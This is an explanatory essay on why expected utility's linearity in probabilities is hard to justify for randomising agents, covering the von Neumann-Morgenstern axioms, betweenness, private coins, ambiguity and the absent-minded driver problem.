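# Why expected utility's linearity in probabilities is hard to justify for agents that randomise

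## What does it mean for utility to be linear in probabilities?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when one does not know what an act will lead to. It assigns a number, a utility, to each possible outcome and values an option at the average of those numbers, using the outcomes' probabilities only as weights. Value is therefore linear in probabilities, which means that raising the chance of a prize by one percentage point, at the expense of some fixed alternative, adds the same value whether the chance started at 5% or 95%. This assumption looks harmless when the probabilities come from a roulette wheel, but it is harder to defend when the agent produces them itself, by tossing a coin or by deciding how often to do one thing rather than another.

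The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Walking dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 5, and leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 4.4 and carrying it only 4. So the theory needs a utility scale on which the sizes of differences can be compared, not just a ranking of outcomes.

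Many economists of the early twentieth century doubted that numerical utilities measure anything beyond the order of a person's preferences. Ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only that order, a challenge that Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses to introduce the subject. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that economists seemed to have abandoned numerical utility for good when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived it almost at once in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Daniel Bernoulli had averaged utilities as early as 1738, but he started from the average. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started only from preferences between gambles and derived the average from them.

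### Lotteries, mixtures and the theorem

A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that results from playing A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a computer-checked proof of the theorem below, works through an example with three outcomes, where A = (0.7, 0.3, 0), B = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and p = 0.6. The first outcome then has probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the whole mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

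Give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Lottery A is worth 8.5, B is worth 3.5, and the mixture is worth 6.5, which is also 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 3.5. In general, a value function V over lotteries is linear when

V(pA + (1 − p)B) = pV(A) + (1 − p)V(B)

for all lotteries A and B and every p between 0 and 1.

Textbooks now usually derive this equation from four conditions on preference, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They apply to all lotteries A, B and C.

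1. Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, or prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A with C is better than B and some other mixture of A with C is worse than B, with neither mixture giving all the weight to one side.
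4. Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above 0.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery L by

V(L) = sum over outcomes x of p(x)u(x),

where p(x) is the probability of x in L. The function u is unique up to scale and zero point: any other function that does the job has the form au + b with a positive. Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit differs in the same way.

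The theorem's axioms guarantee that some linear V fits the agent's ranking of lotteries. Non-linear functions can fit the same ranking. For example, the cube of V is not linear, but it puts all lotteries in the same order as V does. The axioms still restrict the ranking, because many rankings cannot be fitted by any linear function.

In outline, the proof starts with a good lottery G and a bad one W. For any lottery L between them in preference, there is exactly one probability f(L) such that the agent is indifferent between L and a mixture that gives G with probability f(L) and W otherwise. This probability serves as the value of L. Suppose L is now mixed with another such lottery M, with probability p on L. Independence allows L, and then M, to be replaced by its equivalent mixture of G and W. Multiplying the probabilities through then gives G an overall chance of pf(L) + (1 − p)f(M). This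 is the value of the mixture, so value is linear in probabilities. Fishburn proves this for lotteries between two fixed ones and then extends it to all the rest.

Choices involving gambles can measure utility without anyone having to judge how much better one option feels than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagine someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and who is offered a choice between a cup of coffee and a 50-50 chance of tea or milk. If this person prefers the coffee, its utility is more than halfway from milk's to tea's.

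### Straight and parallel lines

We can draw this when there are three outcomes, with utilities u1 > u2 > u3. Each lottery is a point whose horizontal coordinate is p3, the probability of the worst outcome, and whose vertical coordinate is p1, the probability of the best. The middle outcome has the remaining probability, 1 − p1 − p3. The lotteries fill a right-angled triangle, often named after the economists Jacob Marschak and Mark Machina. Its corners are the three lotteries that give one outcome for certain, and the mixtures of any two lotteries form the line segment between them.

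An indifference curve is a set of lotteries that an agent ranks equally. Independence makes these curves straight. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, then by independence pA + (1 − p)B is as good as pB + (1 − p)B, which is simply B. Every lottery on the line segment from A to B is therefore as good as A and B.

Independence also makes the curves parallel. Mix A and B with some third lottery C, using the same weight p. The two mixtures are again equally good, and the difference between them is p(A − B), so the segment joining them is a shorter copy of the segment from A to B and points the same way. By varying C and p one can carry that direction to any place in the triangle. Algebra gives the same result from the other end. Substituting 1 − p1 − p3 for the middle probability turns the formula for V into

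V = u2 + p1(u1 − u2) − p3(u2 − u3),

and holding V fixed gives a line of slope (u2 − u3)/(u1 − u2), wherever in the triangle one starts.

For agents that randomise, the most important further consequence of linearity is that an expected-utility maximiser never ranks a mixture above both of the lotteries it is made from, nor below both. If V is linear, the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of the two lotteries, so it cannot be higher than both or lower than both. When the maximiser ranks the two lotteries equally, it neither gains nor loses by tossing a coin to choose between them.

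That property is called betweenness, which Chew and Epstein (1989) describe as the requirement that a mixture of two lotteries rank between the two in preference. It is weaker than independence because it keeps the indifference curves in the triangle straight but lets them fan out instead of staying parallel. Weighted utility theory, one of the alternatives to expected utility that Fishburn surveys, is an example. It gives each outcome a positive weight w(x) as well as a utility u(x), and values a lottery at the sum of p(x)w(x)u(x) divided by the sum of p(x)w(x). A lottery has value c when p(x)w(x)(u(x) − c) sums to zero. For each c, this equation describes a straight line, but the line's slope changes with c unless the weights cancel.

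Fishburn also proves that a continuity axiom and a convexity axiom close to betweenness yield expected utility if we add one more condition. The condition is that an agent indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between a 50-50 mixture of A with C and a 50-50 mixture of B with C. An argument against preferring mixtures to their parts is therefore at best an argument for betweenness. Someone who wants full linearity also needs an argument that the indifference lines are parallel.

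Even betweenness describes people's choices poorly. Camerer and Ho, in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, report widespread experimental violations and rule out intransitive preferences as the source. This doesn't settle how an agent ought to choose, which is the issue here, but it makes it hard to call the axiom a truism.

### What the theorem takes for granted

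The 1944 axioms state a form of betweenness rather than independence. If v is better than u, then any mixture of the two is better than u, and if v is worse than u, then any mixture is worse than u. According to Fishburn, independence is missing because the book's axioms apply to whole classes of equally good prospects, which the original edition did not mention. Speaking of "the" mixture of two such classes assumes that swapping a component for an equally good one leaves the mixture as good as before. This assumption is independence for indifference, so the notation already includes the condition on which the theory most depends.

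The set-up also assumes that the agent has preferences over every mixture of the lotteries in the domain, including mixtures that it will never meet or could not bring about. It takes the probabilities as given, too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern speak of events with "stated probabilities" and read these as long-run frequencies, because a subjective estimate would not give them a firm enough base for measuring utility. They add that one could axiomatise probability and preference together. On either reading, a probability is a fact or a belief about the prospect on offer, and the agent does not choose it, just as the drinker in their example does not operate the device that fills the glass.

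The most far-reaching assumption is reduction, which treats a compound lottery, whose prizes are themselves lotteries, as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists it as a fifth axiom. Li's version doesn't need the axiom because it defines a mixture as the list of multiplied-out probabilities. The usual reason for accepting reduction, given in a lecture on mixed strategies from MIT OpenCourseWare's *17.810/17.811*, is that if preferences are about outcomes, two gambles that give the same outcomes equally often must have equal value.

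Reduction matters because the standard defence of independence depends on it. Fishburn presents that defence by treating pA + (1 − p)C as a two-stage gamble, in which a first draw decides between A and C and the winner is then played out. The other option, pB + (1 − p)C, leads to C with the same probability, and the agent is equally well off in that branch either way, so only the comparison of A with B should count. This argument is persuasive for two-stage gambles, but the axiom ranks one-stage lotteries. Applying the argument to them requires reduction, the assumption that the staging makes no difference. Staging does make a difference to actual people. Camerer and Ho find that violations of betweenness are less systematic when they present mixtures in compound form, and they attribute this to a failure of reduction.

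Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves ask whether a person might get some satisfaction or discomfort from the mere act of taking a chance, which an average of utilities would leave out. They answer that their axioms do not try to avoid this possibility, and that the reduction axiom comes closest to excluding it. They find that axiom plausible unless one has a more refined psychology than economics then had. They also concede that they have practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They defend the betweenness axioms by arguing that the two alternatives exclude one another, so they cannot complement each other as tea and milk might when consumed together. This defence does not address an agent that cares about the randomisation itself.

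### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numerical utility for a theory of games, and in many games a player does best to randomise. Von Neumann had proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for finite two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states that each player in such a game has a mixed strategy, a rule for picking among strategies with certain probabilities, that secures the best guaranteed expected gain or loss. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to find this strategy. Suppose the first player's payoffs are 3 and −2 in the top row and −4 and 3 in the bottom row. The first player should then choose the top row with probability 7/12. If the payoffs are instead 4 and −2 in the top row and −6 and 4 in the bottom row, their order is unchanged, but the right probability is 5/8.

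So the theory made use of randomising players from the start, while its axioms describe someone who faces gambles that come from outside. The axioms don't distinguish the two cases, because the description of a lottery doesn't include how its probabilities arose. But the origin of the probabilities matters a good deal when judging the arguments for linearity, and there are three origins to distinguish.

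The probability may come from the world, as the 0.6 chance of rain does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the weather is a "state", something outside the decision-maker's control that affects how the act turns out. The axioms seem most natural in this case.

The agent may instead create the probability with a private coin, a random device whose result nobody else can see, predict or react to before the agent has acted. For example, a walker who tosses a coin indoors and takes the umbrella only on heads has combined two lotteries, taking the umbrella and leaving it, into a new one. The toss doesn't make rain more likely, and nobody has had a chance to respond to it.

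An agent may also choose the probability itself. A railway company, for example, may decide to check tickets on one train in ten, and passengers can learn that rate. Moving to one train in five changes how often an inspector appears, and it also changes how many people travel without a ticket, both on trains with an inspector and on trains without one. The company chooses this probability rather than forecasting its own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to agents assigning probabilities to the acts they are deliberating about. Whether or not they are right, their objection does not apply to a frequency that the agent chooses.

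The company's outcome map links its decision to a lottery. An outcome map is the function from what an agent does, including how it randomises, to the resulting distribution over outcomes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms constrain how the agent ranks the lotteries this map produces, but not the map itself.

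## What does a private coin make linear, and what does it leave open?

The statement that expected utility is linear in an agent's strategy combines two claims. Suppose that the agent does a with probability p and b otherwise. Write O(a) and O(b) for the lotteries that the two acts bring on their own, and O(p) for the lottery that results from randomising. The first claim is about the outcome map:

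O(p) = pO(a) + (1 − p)O(b).

The second is about the value function:

V(pO(a) + (1 − p)O(b)) = pV(O(a)) + (1 − p)V(O(b)).

Together, the two conditions make the agent's value linear in p. The first depends on what the rest of the world does when the agent randomises, and the second depends on what the agent cares about, so either can fail while the other holds.

### What the coin secures

The walker who tosses a coin indoors and takes the umbrella only on heads illustrates the first claim. With the umbrella, the walker is certain to be dry but encumbered. Without it, the walker has a 0.4 chance of staying dry with free hands and a 0.6 chance of getting wet. Tossing a fair coin makes the chances 0.5 for dry but encumbered, 0.2 for dry with free hands and 0.3 for wet, which is an even mixture of the two lotteries.

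The general derivation takes one line. Let π(s) be the probability that the world is in state s, and let L(a, s) be the lottery that follows from a in that state. Then O(a) is the sum of π(s)L(a, s) over all states, and randomising gives

O(p) = sum over s of π(s)[pL(a, s) + (1 − p)L(b, s)] = pO(a) + (1 − p)O(b).

This relies on π being the same after heads as after tails, and the same for every p. The coin's privacy guarantees only the first, because someone who cannot see the result may still know the odds and respond to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory needs an account of what it means to assign a probability on the supposition that the agent chooses a given act. When the act is to randomise, that account has to specify whether π stays the same as p changes.

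So the first claim holds for a private coin that is used once, as long as nobody responds to its bias. The single use matters because a probability that governs several decisions can enter the outcome map as a square or a product. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* works out a case of this kind, in which a player can reach two distributions but not an even mixture of them.

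None of this bears on the second claim. Suppose the walker scores the three outcomes at 5, 10 and 0, as before, but ranks lotteries by the average score minus half its standard deviation. Taking the umbrella is worth 5. Leaving it has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 4.9, so it is worth about 1.55. If V were linear, the coin toss would be worth about 3.28, but it has an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so it is worth 2.75. V is therefore not linear here, even though the coin is private and the outcome map is linear.

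An argument for the second claim therefore needs a premise about preference. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley derive linearity from one such premise and a principle that ties belief to known chances. The premise is that once it is settled whether something is true, its chance of being true should not matter. Whether an agent may reasonably value chances for their own sake does not depend on who can see its coin.

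### A guessing game

The first claim can fail in a simple game. The agent plays heads with probability p and tails otherwise, and a predictor guesses which. The agent gets utility 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its expected utility is the probability that the guess is wrong. V is linear throughout, so any curve must come from the outcome map.

Let the predictor guess heads with probability q, independently of the toss. The agent's chance of winning is then

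p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + p(1 − 2q).

For any fixed q this is a straight line in p. If the predictor guesses at random, q = 1/2 and the agent wins half the time whatever it does. If q = 0.7, the agent should always play tails, which wins 70% of the time, and randomising would only lower its chance of winning.

If the predictor can read p but not the coin, q depends on p. The predictor guesses the likelier side, so the agent wins only when the less likely side comes up, with probability min(p, 1 − p). The best choice is p = 1/2, which wins half the time, while playing either side for certain always loses. A predictor that sees the coin is always right, so the agent gets 0 for every p.

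| What the predictor knows | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it guesses at random) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p, but not the coin | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The result of the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the predictor that reads p, the agent prefers an even chance of heads and tails to either one for certain. This preference does not violate betweenness, although it appears to. Choosing either side for certain leads to a sure loss, and an even mixture of two sure losses is still a sure loss. Setting p = 1/2 leads to a different lottery, which the agent could not have built by mixing those two. The agent's preferences satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

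Suppose we change the game slightly so that the agent first tosses a fair private coin to decide whether to set p at 0.2 or 0.8, and the predictor then reads the setting. The agent wins with probability 0.2 at either setting, so it wins with probability 0.2 overall. If it sets p = 0.5 directly, it wins with probability 0.5, although it plays heads half the time under both arrangements. Linearity holds for the preliminary coin, which chooses between two lotteries whose odds are already settled. It does not follow when the agent chooses the probability itself, because changing p changes the lotteries on offer.

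The value is also linear against the predictor that sees the coin, because this predictor treats heads from a toss exactly as it would treat heads from a firm decision. The first claim requires only that an act have the same consequences whether it comes from a toss or from a decision. This holds when the coin is private and nobody responds to its bias, and also when the predictor sees the result. The value is nonlinear when others know the odds but not the result.

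Arguments about rational choice often rely on the first claim without stating it. In *Complete Class*, Demski (2018) considers rules for turning observations into actions, each of which has an expected loss in each possible state of the world. He treats the set of achievable losses as convex (containing the line segment between any two of its points) because an agent can always mix two rules. That is correct if the state doesn't depend on the coin or its bias. Demski later describes a mixed strategy as one that depends on observed coin flips, which he includes in the description of the world. This works well enough for a private coin, but it makes the probability something the world supplies, so it leaves out the case where others read p.

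A commenter under the post comes close to stating the distinction, reporting researcher Scott Garrabrant's view that arguments of this type fail once one properly accounts for what the agent controls. The commenter is unsure whether the view makes sense. The guessing game suggests that it does, at least for a probability that the agent sets and others can read.

Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) treats the probabilities themselves as the players' acts. An outcome of the game is the list of probability distributions the players choose, and each player's utility need only be continuous in them. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, the players cooperate with probabilities p and q and receive 2q − p and 2p − q. If q is fixed, the first player's payoff falls linearly as p rises. But each player rejects outcomes in which the other gets more, so both accept only outcomes with p = q. The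 first player's payoff is then p, and the best acceptable outcome is for both to cooperate with certainty. So even when value is linear in p, a player who calculates with the other's behaviour held fixed can choose the wrong act.

### An urn of unknown composition

An agent can also value its own coin non-linearly when nothing reads p. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments made this a standard problem. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, in a proportion the agent doesn't know. One bet pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and another pays 1 if it is black. An agent that won't assign a probability to red may judge each bet by its worst case, the lowest expected utility over all the compositions it thinks possible. If it rules none out, each bet is worth 0, since the urn may hold no balls of the winning colour.

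Now let the agent bet on red with probability p and on black otherwise, and let r be the fraction of red balls. It wins with probability

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

For each r this is a straight line in p. It equals 1 − p when r = 0, p when r = 1, and something in between for other values of r, so the randomised bet is worth its worst case, min(p, 1 − p). This is the same function as in the game against a predictor that reads p but not the coin. A fair coin is worth 1/2 because half of r plus half of 1 − r is 1/2 whatever r is. Randomising still helps when the agent knows more. If it knows that between 40 and 60 balls are red, each bet is worth 0.4 and the fair coin is still worth 0.5.

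This calculation assumes that the urn's composition cannot depend on the toss. If somebody fills the urn after seeing the coin, they could use only balls of the colour the agent won't bet on. The worst case is then 0, as it is against a predictor that sees the coin.

The curve has a different source in each example. In the guessing game, the predictor's response makes the outcome map nonlinear. In the urn example, the outcome map is linear for every possible composition of the urn, and the curve comes from how the agent handles not knowing which composition is the actual one. If the agent assigns red a single probability, the curve becomes a straight line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many expected utility theorists read probabilities as degrees of belief. On that reading, the agent can give red a probability of 1/2, which makes both bets and every coin toss between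 them worth 1/2.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent must have a single, precise probability. His argument is a variant of the Dutch book, in which an agent's beliefs are shown to be irrational by the bets they lead it to take or refuse, here over a sequence of offers. If he is right, the worst-case agent is irrational, and we can't learn how to choose from its preference for the coin. His argument doesn't apply to the guessing game, because the agent there has precise probabilities and the predictor really does respond to p.

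### Tossing before and after

Theorists usually describe the difference between the two valuations of the coin as one of timing. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, call a toss "ex ante" if it comes before the state of the world is settled and "ex post" if it comes after. In the standard extension of the worst-case rule to both kinds, the agent takes the worst case of the average for an ex post toss, and the average of the worst cases for an ex ante toss. For a fair coin at the urn, with every composition possible, these are

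- ex post: the minimum over r of ½r + ½(1 − r), which is ½;
- ex ante: ½ times the minimum of r, plus ½ times the minimum of 1 − r, which is 0.

The second formula picks a separate composition for each side of the coin, as if the urn could depend on the toss. Akita and Nakamura justify it on the grounds that after an ex ante toss the agent always holds a bet with unknown odds, and they don't suppose that anyone tampers with the urn. This is true, and it explains why an agent that judges its position afresh after the toss would see no benefit. But it is no reason for an agent that judges the whole plan in advance to dismiss the coin. If the toss and the composition are independent, the plan wins with probability 1/2 for every composition, whichever comes first. An agent that values the two orders differently gives up an analogue of reduction, the assumption that the staging of a gamble makes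 no difference.

Akita and Nakamura build their theory on axioms about this staging, four of which matter here. A "constant" option has known odds that don't depend on the state.

- Attraction to ex post randomisation: the agent likes an ex post toss between two bets at least as much as an ex ante toss with the same odds.
- Indifference to the timing of constant options: when one of the two options is constant, the timing does not matter, because mixing it in cannot smooth out the other's dependence on the state.
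- Ex ante aversion to randomisation: an ex ante toss between two prospects is never better than the better of them.
- Independence of constant options: if two prospects share a constant part with the same weight, replacing that part by another constant option leaves their ranking unchanged.

Together with some standard conditions, these conditions hold exactly when the agent acts as if it first chose how wide a range of probabilities to consider, with a penalty that rises as the range narrows, and then applied the worst-case rule within that range. Its preferences over lotteries with known odds remain linear, so it can satisfy independence for those lotteries and still violate it when it tosses a coin to choose between bets with unknown odds.

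In one of their examples, there are two states, and one bet pays 1 in the first while the other pays 1 in the second. The agent may use any range of width 1/2 for the probability of the first state, without penalty. For the first bet it picks the range from 1/2 to 1, and for the second it picks the range from 0 to 1/2, so each bet is worth 1/2. For an ex ante toss between the bets it must use one range for both, so the toss is worth only 1/4. In choices among single bets this agent behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who thinks the two states equally likely, and only the offer of an ex ante toss distinguishes them.

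That violates betweenness because the toss is worse than both of its parts, whereas the ex post toss at Ellsberg's urn is better than both. The axioms do not settle which attitude is right. Replacing aversion to ex ante randomisation with indifference gives the standard worst-case rule, and Akita and Nakamura also characterise a version with attraction. They motivate aversion by suggesting that a toss between a bet on the temperature in Athens and one on the temperature in Beijing makes two unfamiliar facts matter instead of one. Experiments find that people tend to avoid bets that depend on more unknowns, but the experiment Akita and Nakamura cite compares bets on coloured balls, without an ex ante toss. It is better evidence for the psychology behind the axiom than for the axiom, and it gives no reason to think that a rational agent should share this aversion.

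### Can an agent keep its coin private?

The good properties of a private coin matter little unless real agents can have one, and defenders of the assumption reply that they easily can. A pseudo-random generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of random-looking bits. If the generator is secure, nobody with realistic computing power who lacks the seed can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. An agent's habits and reasoning are rarely this hard to predict, and others may learn to predict them, so it makes sense to single out random bits as the part of its behaviour that stays hidden.

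This is a good reply to the worry that perfect privacy is an idealisation. Suppose that in the guessing game the predictor always reads p and also sees the coin 1% of the time. A fair coin then wins with probability 0.99 × 1/2 = 0.495 rather than 0.5, so a small leak lowers the chance of winning only slightly.

The reply is weaker against a predictor that can inspect or copy the agent. Anyone who has the agent's program and seed can compute its pseudo-random bits in advance. The agent is then like the player whose coin the predictor sees, and it gains nothing by tossing. It would need a source of randomness that the predictor cannot observe, such as a physical process that happens after the prediction.

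Hiding the random bits also does not hide p. Someone who has the program but not the seed cannot predict the agent's choice, but can read the probability of each option from the program. Many agents want this. The railway company keeps secret which trains it will inspect, because passengers would otherwise dodge fares on the rest, but it may publish its inspection rate to deter them. Even though its coin is completely private, the number of people who buy tickets need not be linear in that rate.

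## Why can an expected-utility maximiser's value be non-linear in the probability it chooses?

In the guessing game, the agent's value is non-linear in p because a predictor reads p and responds to it. Value can also be non-linear when nobody else is involved, if the agent applies the same probability more than once. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example, a driver who cannot remember how far along the road he is.

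### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home on a highway with two junctions. Turning off at the first takes him into a disastrous area, which has utility 0. Turning off at the second takes him home, which has utility 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which has utility 1. The junctions look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

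He would like to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, but he can't because he can't tell the junctions apart. If he plans to exit, he turns off at the first junction and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. So the best he can do without randomising is 1.

Now suppose that he uses a random device at each junction, continuing with probability p, and that the two draws are independent. He ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p². The value of this policy is

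V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Using a fair coin has an expected utility of 1.25, more than either deterministic plan. The best choice is p = 2/3, which has an expected utility of 4/3 and gives him a 1/3 chance of disaster, a 2/9 chance of getting home and a 4/9 chance of the motel.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so he does not violate independence. His value is linear in the probabilities of the three outcomes. But the same p governs two draws, so those probabilities are 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p², and his value is not linear in p.

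In the Marschak-Machina triangle, the driver's indifference curves are straight, and only the set of lotteries available to him is curved. With utilities of 4, 1 and 0, the indifference curves are parallel lines with a slope of 1/3. If p3 is the chance of disaster and p1 the chance of getting home, the available lotteries lie on the curve p1 = p3(1 − p3), which starts and ends on the bottom edge of the triangle. The highest indifference line he can reach touches this curve at p3 = 1/3.

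### One toss at the start or one at each junction

The driver could instead toss a single coin in the bar, planning to continue at every junction with probability q and to exit at every junction otherwise. This is a mixed strategy, which chooses at random among complete plans once, at the start. Its expected value is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which is linear in q and never more than 1. It also gives him no chance of getting home, because getting home requires different acts at the two junctions and each plan has him do the same thing at both.

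Piccione and Rubinstein point out that, whether its memory is good or bad, an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixed strategy to every deterministic plan, because a mixed strategy is only a mixture of the lotteries that those plans produce. The driver's policy of continuing with probability 2/3 is instead a behavioural strategy, in which the driver makes a separate random draw at each decision point.

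The distinction between mixed and behavioural strategies is unimportant for a player with perfect recall, which remembers at every decision everything it has observed and done. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for such a player, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy and vice versa. Equivalent strategies give every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

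A player can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all its random draws in advance, one for each situation in which it might have to act, to get a complete plan. This works as long as no situation comes up twice in the same play. To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, the player considers only the plans that agree with what it has done so far, works out the probability that a plan drawn from among them prescribes each act at this point, and draws an act with those probabilities. This works as long as the player remembers its earlier acts.

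Bad memory can rule out either construction. A walker might turn left or right, forget which way she turned, and then have to turn left or right again. If she tosses a coin at the start, she can turn left twice with probability 1/2 and right twice with probability 1/2. Separate draws at each turn can't produce this lottery, because if two left turns are as likely as two right turns, each has a probability of at most 1/4. The driver can get home with separate draws but not with a plan drawn in advance, because the plan contains one act for "a junction" and he would use it at both junctions.

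Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's inability to distinguish between two points on the same path "absentmindedness". They also prove a result by the mathematician John Isbell (1957), that randomising can be strictly better than every deterministic plan only if the agent is absentminded. If no situation can recur, expected utility is linear in the probabilities the agent uses in any one situation, with the rest of its strategy fixed. The agent can therefore switch to the best single act there without lowering its expected utility, and then do the same in every other situation. If a situation can recur, some outcome requires different acts on the two occasions. If that outcome has utility 1 and all others have utility 0, only a randomising agent has any chance of getting more than 0.

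Non-linearity alone does not make randomising worthwhile. Suppose the walker gets 1 for turning the same way twice and 0 otherwise, and turns left with probability a the first time and b the second. Her expected value is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is linear in a and in b separately, but not in the two together. Tossing a separate fair coin at each turn gives her an expected value of 1/2, which is less than the 1 she gets for certain by always turning left or always turning right.

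In general, the value of any finite decision problem of this kind is a polynomial in the probabilities the agent chooses, and every polynomial is the value of some such problem (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*). Absentmindedness raises the polynomial's degree. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can continue up to three times, and gets 10 if it exits on the third occasion, 1 if it never exits and 0 otherwise. Continuing with probability c is worth 10c² − 9c³. The best choice is c = 20/27, which is worth about 1.83, whereas the deterministic plans are worth 0 and 1.

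Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no method can solve every large instance in reasonable time. A commercial solver that Tewolde and colleagues tried failed on all but tiny instances.

Such problems can also arise without a driver who has amnesia. In Isbell's interpretation, the decision-maker is an organisation that gives the same simple instructions to many agents, who act on different occasions and can't communicate. Tewolde and colleagues give the further example of testing AI systems in simulation, which is informative only if the system can't tell a test from real use or remember whether it has been tested before.

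### Deciding at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein regard the example as a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he starts to carry it out. Suppose he has chosen p = 2/3 and reaches a junction. He knew he would, so he has learned nothing. If he made the trip many times, he would reach the first junction on every trip and the second on two-thirds of them, so 3/5 of his visits would be to the first. He therefore assigns probability α = 3/5 to being at the first junction.

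Suppose he now asks which p would be best from here on. From the first junction, a policy of continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², and from the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The average of these,

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

is highest at p = 1/3, so he wants to continue half as often as he planned. The only policy that passes this test is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 from the start, less than the 4/3 he could have had.

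The mistake is to keep α fixed while p varies, as though α did not depend on the driver's choice. He calculated α = 3/5 by assuming he continues with probability 2/3, and with a different p he would reach the second junction more or less often. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that being at the second junction is not a state in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, because it depends on what the driver did at the first.

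He can ask a narrower question instead: is it better to continue or to exit just this once, if he will use p on any other occasion? At the first junction, exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4 − 3p. At the second, exiting is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1, so continuing loses 3. He is certain to reach the first junction and reaches the second with probability p. Weighting each gain by the chance of being there gives

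1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p,

which is the slope of V. When p = 2/3, continuing gains 2 at the first junction and loses 3 at the second, where he arrives two times in three, so the total is zero. In terms of his beliefs, exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. (These figures are higher than 4/3 because they average over visits to junctions, and the trips that get past the first junction count twice.)

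More generally, if an agent changes how often it takes some act, its value changes at a rate equal to the sum of the gains from taking that act on single occasions, each weighted by the probability of reaching that occasion. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal policy therefore passes the narrower test, meaning that no one-off departure from it looks better to an agent with these beliefs. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the approach to games with several players and show that every finite game has an equilibrium of this type.

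The driver has to weight each junction by how often he expects to visit it. Suppose he instead divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the junctions on that trip. With p = 2/3, he then gives 2/3 to the first junction, so continuing looks worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, and he departs from the best policy. Piccione and Rubinstein show that beliefs of this kind can also lead an agent to accept a series of bets that loses money on average, but they do not commit to one definition of beliefs.

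Critics questioned whether there was a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those on the road but do not conflict with them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that one should describe decision problems so that no two indistinguishable decisions lie on the same path, and that the paradox then disappears. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that keeping to the best initial plan is the right rule, and doubt only that either way of reasoning at the junction is valid in every case.

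The arithmetic also explains how the driver can be indifferent between his two acts and still care about p. If he changes his odds on one occasion only, his value changes linearly, and at p = 2/3 it doesn't change at all, because the two acts are then equally good. If he changes his policy by ε, however, his odds change at both junctions, and

V(p + ε) = V(p) + (4 − 6p)ε − 3ε².

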